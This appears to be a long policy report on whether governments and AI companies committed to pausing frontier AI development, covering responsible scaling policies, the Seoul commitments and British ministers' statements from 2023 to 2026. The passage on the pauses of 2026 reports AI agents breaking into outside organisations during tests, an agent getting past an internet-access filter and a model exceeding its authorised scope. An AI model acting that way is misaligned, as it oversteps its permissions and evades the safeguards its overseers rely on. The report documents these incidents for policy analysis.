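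Amazon did not answer the question about stopping. It judged the risk of its Titan models by asking whether they let a malicious person do more harm than internet access alone would, and found that they did not. That comparison could have served as a threshold if Amazon had said what it would do with a model that failed it. Instead it listed questions that science had yet to settle: what counts as a capability, how capability relates to risk, and how to provably enforce limits on an AI. Anthropic faced the same uncertainty but promised to act on imperfect tests.

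Meta began its section on scaling by citing its "deep experience and commitment" in building AI systems responsibly. Matthew Gray, who read the policies for MIRI, summed up the company's position as a belief in open source and thought it was "fighting the brief at several points". Meta's support for open source matters to the question of a halt because nobody can recall a model once it has been released openly.

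### How outsiders scored the answers

Within days, Ó hÉigeartaigh and 14 colleagues had compared the six earlier respondents' answers with the government's paper. The group included academics from Oxford and Cambridge, specialists in AI regulation, a forecaster and people working on the security of language models. Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence published the results. For each of the 42 practices, the researchers gave a company two points if it met the practice, one if it might, and none if it didn't, for a maximum of 84. At least two people assigned or checked every score. The group also published its spreadsheet so that readers could try different scores.

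| Company | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | B |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | C |
| Microsoft | 75% | C |
| OpenAI | 74% | C |
| Amazon | 58% | E |
| Meta | 48% | F |

DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI lost most of their points on responsible capability scaling. Anthropic did best there, as the only company with a published policy. It lost most of its points on training data, because it seems to have thought the government was asking only about its users' data. The reviewers noted that OpenAI had not clarified whether its coming policy would set thresholds in advance, require extra mitigations at each threshold, or include preparations to pause. Their report includes no replies from the companies.

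These totals are a poor measure of readiness to stop. Every practice counts equally, so preparing to pause is worth two points out of 84, the same as offering outsiders a way to report bugs. All seven scaling practices together are worth 14. A company could ignore them, get full marks elsewhere and finish with 83%, ahead of Anthropic. OpenAI trails the two companies just above it by about one point, a gap that one reviewer's "maybe" could close. The reviewers scored what companies wrote, which was reasonable in a few days but could not show whether a company would keep its promises.

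Writing for MIRI, Nate Soares judged the policies on whether they were any good, rather than on whether they matched the government's list. He would have given every company an F, though "some a much higher F" than others, because he thought all of them would impose huge and unnecessary risks on the world. He ranked Anthropic first, closely followed by OpenAI, and Meta last. He welcomed it as a first step when companies noted conditions under which they would pause, but complained that even the most conscientious ones gave vague conditions for stopping and kept growth as the default.

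Gray ranked OpenAI and Anthropic about equal and put DeepMind well above Microsoft, partly because he mistakenly thought Microsoft had never mentioned biological risks. Microsoft had promised to test for dangerous capabilities, including ones related to biosecurity. Both rankings came from quick readings of long documents, so their finer distinctions deserve little weight. Gray himself thought that a meaningful evaluation would require looking at the companies' track records.

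Only Anthropic's policy had a halting rule, and it still had an important gap. Anderson-Samways and colleagues compared the policy with the government's guidance and recommended that Anthropic define risk thresholds that outsiders could verify.

### From Bletchley to Seoul

OpenAI answered the reviewers' questions seven weeks after they asked them. Its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, scores each category of risk as low, medium, high or critical, before and after mitigations. According to Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023), OpenAI would deploy only models scored medium or below, and would stop developing a model if it could not bring the risk below critical. A model that remained at "high" could therefore be developed further but not deployed. The chief executive would take day-to-day decisions and inform the board.

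Google DeepMind followed with a first, trial version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which sets out to identify the capability levels at which a model poses heightened risk, detect when a model reaches them, and prepare mitigation plans in advance. The framework cites the British government's October paper alongside the policies of METR, Anthropic and OpenAI. The government's paper therefore had some influence on a company that had given no halting condition in 2023, although planning mitigations is not the same as promising to stop without them.

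Britain and South Korea held a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, and 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on its first day. All seven companies that had answered Donelan signed, along with Cohere, G42, IBM, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. In it, the company would explain how it measured risk, when a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and how it would stay below that threshold.

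According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the companies promised that in the most extreme circumstances they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations could not keep the risks below the thresholds. In October 2023, the government had only advised developers to prepare to pause, and just one company had committed to stopping training. Seven months later, 16 companies, including firms from China and the United Arab Emirates, had made a promise that covered development as well as deployment.

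The Seoul wording is stronger than the October paper's about what a developer must do, but looser about when. Under the October paper, a developer stops when the agreed mitigations are not in place, whereas under the Seoul commitments it stops when mitigations *cannot* keep the risk below the threshold. A company whose security upgrade is six months late could argue that the upgrade will work once finished, and carry on training. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who was leading an international report on AI safety, read the promise more strictly. He welcomed it as a commitment to halt models that pose extreme risks until the companies can make them safe, and added that other regulation would obviously have to accompany it.

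Each company would also set its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", so the 16 companies could make the same promise but stop at different points. Yi Zeng, who directs a centre for long-term AI in China, asked in the same UK government release for thresholds that work across companies and countries, but the commitments did not include any. The companies agreed to pause under certain conditions, but none agreed to stop because another had.

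### What became of the Seoul promise

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) records that three of the 16 companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already had detailed policies at the time of the Seoul summit. The 2025 edition lists 12 companies with published policies in December 2025, by which time four more companies had joined the commitments. Ten of the 12 were among the original 16. IBM, Inflection, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai, the other six of the original 16, were not on the list ten months after the deadline. Inflection is the only one missing of the seven companies that had responded to the British government.

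The new frameworks were a real change for some companies. Microsoft's 2023 answer to Donelan had described only checks on release, and did not commit to a pause or say when one would end. In a later submission to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the company promised that if it identified a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate, it would "pause development and deployment" until mitigation practices had improved enough to meet the risk. Just before the Paris summit, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) reaffirmed the promises the company had made at Bletchley and Seoul.

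Written policies had become more common and somewhat more demanding. Outsiders were also examining them much more closely than in the week before Bletchley. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* applied 65 weighted criteria to the 12 frameworks, drawing on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. New laws had started to refer to the frameworks too, so a company's promises could now matter to a regulator. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its duties under California's and the European Union's rules, OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

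### Anthropic withdraws its pledge

Anthropic made the first promise and was also the company that openly withdrew it. An intermediate edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* described the 2023 policy as a "first-of-its-kind" commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, and included a section on restricting deployment and further scaling. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a comprehensive rewrite. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic had dropped the pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

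The reason was competition. In 2023, Anthropic's original policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, but now a capable commercial rival was enough. A recent version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* recommends what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risks reliably low, which one company's restraint cannot achieve if the others carry on. It lists the capability thresholds that call for stronger mitigations alongside the measures Anthropic itself plans to take.

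METR's worry in 2023 about incautious rivals is a serious argument for the change. But the exception applies when the race is close, which is when a company has the strongest commercial reasons to keep going and a pledge to stop is most needed. If every leading company adopted the same exception, each could cite the others and none would stop. Outsiders would also have to judge the size of Anthropic's lead, as well as its test results, to tell whether it had broken its pledge.

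The revision is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments. Anthropic had promised not to develop a model at all if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds, and the government's account of that promise contains no exception for a close race. A company could keep to the wording by setting thresholds that take account of what its rivals are doing, but the thresholds would then reflect competition as well as danger.

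### The pauses of 2026

The news site Transformer titled its article on the new policy *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). Within six months, both Anthropic and OpenAI had voluntarily paused some of their work. Most of these pauses followed incidents, and only one was clearly connected to a threshold written in advance.

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then suspended part of its reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards. Axios reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), that the suspension lasted two weeks and covered training of OpenAI's latest models for deployment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned training run stayed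 on hold until 28 August.

The case with a threshold overlapped with this one. On 7 August, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the critical level for cyber capabilities. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI had defined the critical level years earlier, and the pause applied where safeguards were missing, so this comes close to what the British government had described in 2023. But the pause was partial, and it came less than three weeks after OpenAI had traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, so the incident and the threshold probably both played a part.

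OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra had crossed the critical threshold, and began releasing it two days later, with its full cyber capabilities restricted to a small group of testers. That does not by itself contradict the rule of December 2023, which concerned the risk left after mitigations. A model with critical capabilities may pose less risk if the developer restricts them well enough. But no lasting halt followed, and OpenAI itself judged whether the restrictions were good enough.

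Anthropic's pauses were narrower. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured evaluations. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused some higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Its competitive position did not prevent it from stopping these activities. But suspending some training environments is a much smaller sacrifice than suspending a frontier model, so the episode is weak evidence of what the company would do if the decision were closer and it had more to lose.

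OpenAI stopped again in September. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), traced the decision to 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that run and announced that it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Both accounts attributed the pause to agents' actions rather than a test score. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

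The September pause covered much more of OpenAI's work than the August pauses and had no fixed length. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. A conditional pause is supposed to end this way, but OpenAI had not agreed those safeguards in advance, and it alone would decide when they were sufficient.

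## What did ministers and officials say about halting AI development?

During the pauses of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to stop and resume. By then MPs, peers and journalists had spent more than three years asking British ministers whether the government would support a halt or order one. A minister could reject the idea, support it, deflect it by answering without taking a side, or stay silent when there was an occasion to speak. Silence is the hardest to interpret, because a minister who leaves a pause out of one speech may have discussed it in another. The table lists the government's responses to particular proposals.

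| Date | Speaker | Proposed halt | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 April 2023 | Paul Scully, junior technology minister | Six-month general pause | Deflection |
| Spring 2023 | Foreign Office, in a written answer to a peer | The same pause, sought through the UN Security Council | Deflection |
| 20 April 2023 | Tom Tugendhat, security minister | Stopping AI development altogether | Rejection |
| 26 October 2023 | Rishi Sunak, Prime Minister | Moratorium on advanced development | Rejection, according to a press report |
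| 29 January 2026 | Baroness Lloyd of Effra, junior technology minister | International moratorium on superintelligence | Deflection in form, close to rejection in substance |
| 11 September 2026 | Government spokesperson | Legal power to shut down a model in an emergency | Rejection |
| 13 September 2026 | Angela Rayner, Housing Secretary | Slowdown suggested by the head of Anthropic | Deflection |

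None of these responses supported a halt, but ministers backed the conditional pause, without naming it, whenever they urged companies to adopt responsible capability scaling.

### Before the summit was announced

An MP asked the technology secretary on 30 March 2023 to respond to the open letter, a day after news of it broke. Scully replied for the department on 17 April in a written answer, republished in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He wrote that people had questioned whether some of the signatures were genuine, and that some researchers whose work the signatories cited had apparently raised concerns. He also noted that the letter was "not expressly targeted towards the UK or any other government".

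That was true of the main demand, but Scully did not mention the letter's fallback, a moratorium imposed by governments.

He then presented the government's existing plans as an answer to the letter. The white paper proposed a central team that would monitor future risks with the help of industry, academia and civil society, and Scully called this "aligned with the calls to action in FLI's letter". He added that the government's mix of regulation, technical standards and methods for checking AI systems fitted with efforts to develop shared safety protocols. The signatories, however, had wanted experts to write those protocols during a pause in training, and Scully did not address the pause.

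A peer asked the Foreign Office what plans the government had to work with partners on the UN Security Council to pause advanced AI for six months. In its answer (HL7071), the Foreign Office repeated that the letter did not target any government. It agreed that a collaborative approach with international partners was "fundamental to addressing AI risk", but did not mention the Security Council. Britain has a permanent seat there and could have raised the matter no matter who the letter was addressed to.

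The two answers share several phrases almost word for word, which suggests that departments were working from an agreed line. So somebody in government had probably thought about how to respond to the letter. That falls far short of appraising a moratorium, and neither answer mentions such an appraisal.

On 20 April, three days after Scully's reply, Tugendhat spoke in Belfast at CyberUK, the government's cyber security conference. He acknowledged that people could understand the calls to stop AI development "altogether". But according to LBC's *‘Genie won’t go back in the bottle’ on AI, says security minister* (2023), a Press Association report, he argued that nobody could put the genie back in the bottle, just as nobody could "write laws against maths".

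Tugendhat's other reasons were about national security. Vladimir Putin had remarked that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and China, with its huge datasets, was a strong rival. Tugendhat thought Britain was one of the few liberal democracies besides the United States that could credibly lead in AI, and that it could stay ahead with investment and co-operation. Like the signatories, he considered it essential to be confident of controlling artificial general intelligence, a system that could match people at most intellectual work, by the time anyone built it. But he compared trying to stop development to King Canute trying to hold back the tide, and wanted to gain that confidence through research on aligning such systems with human interests.

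He rejected a broader proposal than the open letter's, which was to pause only the training of the most powerful models. Reporters blurred the difference. City AM's *‘Genie won’t go back in the bottle’ on artificial intelligence* summarised his view as that it would be misguided "to pause further developments", although the words it quoted from him were about stopping altogether. His point about rivals also applies to a six-month pause, unless those rivals joined it, as the signatories wanted.

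All three responses came before Sunak announced the summit on 7 June 2023. They show how ministers reacted to the letter in public, but not what the organisers later decided to put on the agenda.

### A signatory joins the government

Ian Hogarth, the investor who would soon lead the Taskforce, supported a pause in April 2023. In his Financial Times essay *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, which Longreads recommended on 14 April, he wrote that he had signed the open letter and saw it as "a valuable first step in slowing down the race and buying time". He used "God-like AI" to mean a superintelligent computer that learns and develops without supervision and can transform the world around it.

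His own proposals went well beyond six months. He thought authorities could halt work on God-like AI, as they had at times halted gain-of-function research on viruses after laboratory accidents, and regulate narrower systems as they regulate new drugs. In his thought experiment "The Island", researchers trying to build God-like AI would work in one highly secure facility, cut off from outside networks. All other attempts would be illegal, with no end date, and a system could leave the facility for commercial use only once it was provably safe.

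Hogarth compared the arrangement to Cern, the intergovernmental particle physics laboratory near Geneva. He thought governments had until the end of 2023 to take control by regulating access to the most advanced chips. AI laboratories were waiting for new hardware, and he expected models trained in 2024 to use up to 100 times the computing power of the largest existing models. He expected the race to continue, and thought it would probably take a catastrophe to make the public and governments pay attention.

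Sunak's government appointed Ian Hogarth to lead its AI Foundation Model Taskforce two months later. In the government's 18 June press release, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, he welcomed the Prime Minister's plan to "supercharge the field of AI safety", which he thought had lacked resources while AI capabilities accelerated. His emphasis had moved from slowing AI development to speeding up safety research.

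He kept that emphasis in an interview for TIME's *Ian Hogarth* (2023), published on 7 September. He said the Taskforce would prioritise near-term risks, despite the longer-term warnings in his essay. His example was coding tools, which companies were spending heavily to improve and which would also make cyberattacks easier. The Taskforce would also look at whether AI made dangerous pathogens easier to design. TIME described the essay but reported no comment from him on a pause.

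Neither statement retracted the essay. The chair of a government body has good reasons not to campaign for a policy that ministers have turned down, so his silence on two occasions is weak evidence that he had changed his mind. His appointment shows that signing the letter did not disqualify him, but it does not make his essay a government position, because he wrote it as a private investor.

### Sunak, Donelan and the summit

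The Deputy Prime Minister, Oliver Dowden, spoke about the summit at a conference in Washington on 21 September 2023. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) quoted him as saying that one summit could never change the world, but that it could "take a step forward" and create an institutional framework for AI safety. The article looked back at the open letter after six months but quoted nothing from Dowden on the pause.

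Sunak gave his main speech on AI at the Royal Society on 26 October, six days before the summit opened. In the published text, *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), he warned that AI could help people build chemical or biological weapons and that, in the most unlikely but extreme cases, humanity could lose control of AI completely. He quoted a statement by hundreds of experts comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, but said this was not something "people need to be losing sleep over right now".

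He also described the competition that worried the letter's signatories, saying that companies had an incentive to build the best models as quickly as possible and should not be left to assess their own models. He proposed that government test them through the AI Safety Institute, which he announced that day, and did not mention a pause.

Sunak said the UK's answer was "not to rush to regulate", because Britain had a presumption in favour of encouraging innovation and because it was hard to write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand". The signatories had wanted laboratories to stop for the second of these reasons, that nobody understood the systems. The two positions are compatible up to a point, since a government can delay legislation and still ask companies to delay training.

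Sunak also ruled out a pause, according to the press. Milmo (2023), in *Sunak sets up safety body but will not pause tech development*, wrote in the Guardian that the Prime Minister "will not support a moratorium on advanced development of the technology". The speech contains no such refusal, so Sunak may have said it when he took questions. City AM's *Rishi Sunak* shows that he took some and repeated his reasons for not rushing to regulate. The Guardian's article is the clearest evidence of his position before the summit, although the wording is the reporter's.

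The article appeared in print on 27 October, the day the government published its advice that developers prepare to pause. Sunak's two positions were consistent, because that advice concerned only a conditional pause.

On 13 December, six weeks after the summit, Michelle Donelan gave evidence to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (*Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023). Neither she nor the committee's MPs raised the idea of a pause. They argued mostly about legislation. The committee's chair, Greg Clark, asked why the government had no AI bill when its own white paper had expected to place a legal duty on regulators. Donelan replied that every country would have to legislate eventually, but that rushing could stifle innovation and that no country yet fully understood the risks.

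She also had a practical reason for preferring voluntary action, which could start at once. The next set of models would arrive within six months, while passing a law took about a year on average. On her timetable, a new law could not have stopped the release of those models. A voluntary or diplomatic pause would not have faced the same delay, but nobody on the committee raised the idea.

Donelan came closest to the subject when she told MPs that she had called for all the leading companies to adopt "as a minimum something called responsible capability scaling". This was firmer than the October paper, in which officials had offered the same process as one of several options. The process includes being ready to pause, so her remark counts as support for the conditional pause, though she did not explain this to the MPs. Later in the session, the chair asked whether large companies might use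 safety rules to keep out smaller ones. Donelan insisted that the government's safety measures were not about "pulling up the drawbridge and stopping innovation", but she was defending competition rather than answering calls for a moratorium.

### The promise of legislation

Ministers replied to the white paper consultation on 6 February 2024 in the UK Government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024). They made a case for future binding requirements on the few organisations that develop highly capable general-purpose models, and expected every country to need some mandatory measures eventually. But they wrote that acting before they properly understood the risks would make Britain less able to benefit from the technology and to adapt. They set no date for legislation, saying they would legislate when they were "confident that it is the right thing to do". A written statement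 to Parliament the same day, in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 6th February 2024* (2024), added that legislating too soon could burden businesses.

The government's decision to postpone legislation was about timing, and ministers did not present it as a decision about halting AI development. But a government-ordered halt needs a legal basis, and the postponed legislation was the most likely to supply one.

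Labour won the general election that July. Its manifesto had promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", which sounded like the requirements the Conservatives had put off. By December 2025 Labour had not introduced a bill. A Labour contributor complained about this in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) and asked for a much stronger law than the manifesto had described. The law would ban the pursuit of superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than people, in Britain and make the AI Security Institute (the renamed AI Safety Institute) the regulator that enforced the ban. The contributor also wanted Britain to lead negotiations on an international ban.

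### Peers ask for a moratorium

On 8 January 2026, the Conservative peer Lord Fairfax of Cameron opened a House of Lords debate on how the government would keep advanced AI "safe and controllable" (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 8th January 2026*, 2026). He cited a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about future risks from autonomous systems that might escape human control.

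Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) records that on 26 January the Labour peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked what plans the government had to regulate the development of superintelligent AI. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, replied that people disagreed about what superintelligence was and whether anyone could achieve it. She said the AI Security Institute would help the government spot emerging risks, including routes towards superintelligence. When Hunt urged her to start talking to other countries about safety controls, she agreed that collaboration was critical, but said Britain believed in regulating the vast majority of AI "at the point of use".

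Under that approach, a regulator of medicine or finance deals with an AI system when somebody uses it in that field. By then the developer has already trained the system, so the approach offers no obvious way to interrupt a training run. Lloyd's phrase "the vast majority" left room for treating the most powerful models differently, as the manifesto had promised. But when the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones reminded her of that promise and asked where the consultation was, she declined to speculate about future legislation.

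Two other peers challenged the government's reasoning. Viscount Camrose, who had been the minister for AI under Sunak, argued that rules on developing superintelligence would have to be global, because companies can do the research almost anywhere. He asked whether Britain was making full use of its power to bring countries together. Lloyd pointed to trade deals that included discussions on AI, and to an international network for the science of testing, which Britain co-ordinates. Ministers usually argued that regulation could hold back innovation, but Lord Browne of Ladyton, from Lloyd's party, suggested that a lack of regulation can also do so when everybody expects stricter rules later. Lloyd replied that regulators were gaining the skills and information they needed.

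Three days later, Hunt asked what plans the government had to propose "an international moratorium on the development of superintelligent AI", according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026). He thanked ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, for its support.

Lloyd did not use the word "moratorium" in her closing speech. In the ministerial extracts from that debate on Parallel Parliament's page of 29 January, also titled *Superintelligent AI* (2026), she listed the government's work on safety. She said that the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models, that its findings were helping companies strengthen their safeguards, and that a £15 million fund was paying for alignment research. She considered close collaboration between the institute and AI laboratories "the best way to proceed". She added that the Deputy Prime Minister had told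 the UN Security Council the previous autumn that Britain was committed to using AI responsibly, safely, legally and ethically.

She finished by arguing for going ahead. She said Britain aimed to be a global leader in developing and deploying AI, and that this was "the way that will keep us safest of all." In her view, the country's resilience depended on being competitive, and it mattered who built the models. She mentioned more than £500 million for a unit to help British AI companies grow, and five zones for building data centres.

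Lloyd deflected Hunt's proposal without explicitly refusing it. Hersey (2026) reported in *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push* (MLex) that the government had used its strategy to dismiss the call. That seems a fair reading. If leading in AI development keeps Britain safe, then a moratorium on the most advanced AI development would make it less safe, at least if other countries did not observe it. Tugendhat had given much the same reason in 2023, as a minister in a Conservative government.

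On 3 February 2026 another government spokesman in the Lords, Lord Leong, told peers that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, with significant effects on the economy and national security (Parallel Parliament, *Tuesday 3rd February 2026*, 2026). A week earlier, Lloyd had stressed the disagreement over whether superintelligence was possible.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

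Andy Burnham became Prime Minister that summer. In early September Clement-Jones tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government had introduced to protect essential services. The amendment would let the state shut down a malfunctioning AI model, a power he called "a necessary emergency kill switch". He argued that the government lacked a clear legal power to order such a shutdown.

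The government rejected the idea on Friday 11 September. A spokesperson, quoted in LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026), said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", that blocking access to models in the UK would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere, and that companies were responsible for making their products safe. Officials added that they were exploring whether the most serious risks required further targeted and proportionate measures.

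Clement-Jones proposed a power for the government to order a halt, but only in an emergency involving a model that was already running. He did not offer it as a way to prevent development abroad. The government replied mainly by pointing to the limits of switching off AI in one country. That objection would also apply to a British moratorium on training, though less to an international one.

The following day Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow down to give researchers, governments and the industry more time to understand and manage the risks. On Sunday 13 September the broadcaster Lewis Goodall asked Angela Rayner, the Housing Secretary, whether the government would support this. As LBC reported, she replied that the government was already taking steps, that companies had a duty of care, and that Britain was working with international partners.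 When Goodall pressed her on whether Britain would support slower development, she said this was "a matter for the AI Security Institute" and a question of keeping the country safe.

The institute was an odd body to leave the decision to. Donelan had told MPs in 2023 that it had three core functions: evaluating models, doing research and exchanging information with other countries. Its scientists can advise on whether development is getting too dangerous, but it is for ministers to decide whether to support a slowdown. Rayner was not responsible for technology policy and was speaking a day after Amodei's proposal, so her answer may show only that the government had not settled its view.

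Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, joined the technology department as a junior minister in September 2025, according to UK Parliament, and Burnham later gave him a seat at the Cabinet table. In his first speech in the larger role, in October 2026, he said the world was entering "the age of superintelligence" and that developers must build machines that leave people in charge. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* reports that he announced safety tests on the latest models, including Google's Gemini, and was considering stronger protection for hospitals and utilities.

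Journalists asked Narayan whether Britain would join calls for greater international co-ordination on AI security. British rules might achieve little without the United States, which wanted its companies to regulate themselves. Narayan answered that Britain would continue to work with its allies, and would go further than them where necessary to keep the public safe. He did not say whether that might include asking companies to slow down.

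Burnham gave the starkest warning on 30 November, to the Liaison Committee, the senior MPs who question the Prime Minister. He read out advice from the AI Security Institute, which believed, but was not certain, that AI might improve faster than people's ability to "oversee and control" it if nothing changed. Burnham thought the technology was at a tipping point, partly because AI that builds better AI without human involvement had come much closer in recent months.

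*UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), an Associated Press report published by WSOC-TV, lists four guardrails Burnham proposed: people must control AI and be able to step in if it goes wrong, developers must be open with governments and the public, independent experts must have oversight, and the technology must be kept from bad actors. He wanted the G20 to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027, at the end of Britain's year as chair. The report doesn't mention him calling for a pause.

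Burnham's first guardrail could still involve some kind of halt. Being able to "step in" might mean switching off a system that is already running, which is close to the power his government had rejected in September, or stopping a company from training the next one. His four headings do not make clear which he meant, or whether the person stepping in would work for the developer or for a government.

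On the same day, Amodei said that Anthropic would delay the next stage of developing its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety. Burnham had spoken to him two days earlier, but the Associated Press did not report that the Prime Minister had asked for the delay.

Later that week Times Radio asked Narayan about the possibility of AI causing human extinction. "I'm incredibly worried about it," he replied, according to LBC's *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction*. He added that Britain could reduce the risks in the long term only by building the technology itself, "shaped by our values", because otherwise it would depend on companies elsewhere.

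## What did advocates of a pause ask for, and did responsible scaling displace it?

The Future of Life Institute did not ask the summit for the pause it had demanded in March. In *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit*, which the institute dates to 10 September 2023, its director of policy, Brakel (2023), addressed a different set of proposals to Sunak and Donelan. Brakel reminded them of the open letter and quoted its statement that "governments should step in" if laboratories did not stop quickly, but omitted the words that follow in the original, "and institute a moratorium".

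Brakel proposed that governments halt AI systems case by case. A developer could not deploy a system that failed an independent audit, and authorities would immediately end a deployment if they detected unacceptably dangerous behaviour. To get a government licence for a large training run, a company would have to show that it was taking the required precautions. Brakel's draft declaration for the summit did not include a moratorium, but it would have committed countries to mandatory audits, monitoring large concentrations of computing power and meeting again every six months.

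The institute had good access to the organisers. Officials thanked it for helping with the October paper, and the Future of Life Institute (2024) later described itself as a "key civil society participant" at Bletchley. Brakel had advised the government to ask companies for their safety plans before the summit, and Donelan asked for them that month, although the dates don't show where she got the idea. Brakel also listed experts for the preparatory meetings. Although the institute had published the pause letter, his suggestions for auditing included Paul Christiano and Elizabeth Barnes of ARC Evals, the group that published its account of responsible scaling policies 16 days later.

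Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, told Axios in September that he was "pretty hopeful" that the British process was now the best bet for "slowing down" AI development. He wanted China to play a leading role, and pointed to its approval process for chatbots as proof that governments could slow releases. Axios called this a subtle reframing of the six-month pause. In its newsletter that month, *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later*, the institute acknowledged that a pause had "never materialized" and warned the summit's organisers against letting technology companies write the legislation. But in mid-October Aguirre wrote in an online discussion that the pause "should still happen".

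### Protests, caps and a new kind of pause

PauseAI, a campaign group that held its first protest in May 2023, called for a pause throughout the summit preparations. At a London protest in June, PauseAI (2023) urged Sunak to set an example to the countries coming to the summit by pausing the development of more dangerous AI systems in the UK, which the government could have ordered on its own. On 18 July, while the Foreign Secretary, James Cleverly, was chairing the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, the group protested at the Foreign Office and demanded a global pause on the largest training runs. A peer had asked the Foreign Office about a similar pause in the spring.

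The biggest protest came on 21 October. Elmore (2023), in *TOMORROW*, announced events in seven places across six countries, including Parliament Square in London. Protesters there demanded a "global moratorium", according to the local newspaper report *New Pause AI demand for moratorium* (Foot, 2023). PauseAI also protested at Bletchley Park on the first day of the summit. In a written message milder than its slogans, it asked the companies to openly support a pause "in principle", because it thought many of them were frightened of AI but locked in a race.

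Other campaigners wanted a permanent limit. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a global cap on the computing power used to train any AI system. The cap would act as a pause on all training above a fixed level, with no end date. Andrea Miotti worked for Control AI, a campaign group formed in October 2023, and for Conjecture, an AI safety company whose chief executive, Connor Leahy, was invited to the summit. According to *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (2023), 60% of respondents in Britain to a YouGov poll commissioned by Control AI supported a global ban on AI smarter than humans. Campaigners chose the questions, so the figure is weak evidence of how much the public would have given up for a ban.

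In October, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers published *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*. They wanted governments to be ready to order a pause in development if a model showed worrying capabilities. Brakel had suggested Bengio to the organisers as a speaker on misuse.

A civil society letter of 30 October objected to the summit's narrow focus and its guest list. Its signatories wanted more attention to harms that people were already suffering, and were not campaigning for a pause.

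On the same day, two days before the summit, the Future of Life Institute asked for a pause again, in a new form. Its *AI Governance Scorecard and Safety Standards Policy* (2023) takes the four safety levels in Anthropic's policy and attaches legal requirements to all but the lowest. A national authority would have to approve a developer's safety plan before a training run of 10²⁶ operations. A run ten times larger would need approval from a new international agency or, until that existed, from the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members could block it. To deploy the most capable systems, a developer would need a mathematical proof that the model was controllable and met other specifications.

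While governments were enacting these rules, the institute wanted "an immediate pause" on all AI systems that did not meet them. This combined the general and the conditional pause, since it would have applied to every developer, like the March demand, but a developer could escape it by meeting the standard. If nobody could produce the proof, the pause on the most capable systems would never end. It isn't clear whether the pause would also have covered products already on sale, since the standards require audits for some fairly modest systems and no authority was yet carrying them out. The institute seems not to have intended this, because it closed by writing "So let's not pause AI" and asking developers to stop training ever-larger models instead.

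### The charge against responsible scaling

By then, several critics thought that responsible scaling had made it harder to ask for a pause at all. Their complaint can be put as an argument about the summit with three premises:

- Without scaling policies, the organisers would have treated a general pause as a serious option.
- The scaling framework reached the organisers and shaped what they chose to do.
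- The framework took the place that a pause would otherwise have had.

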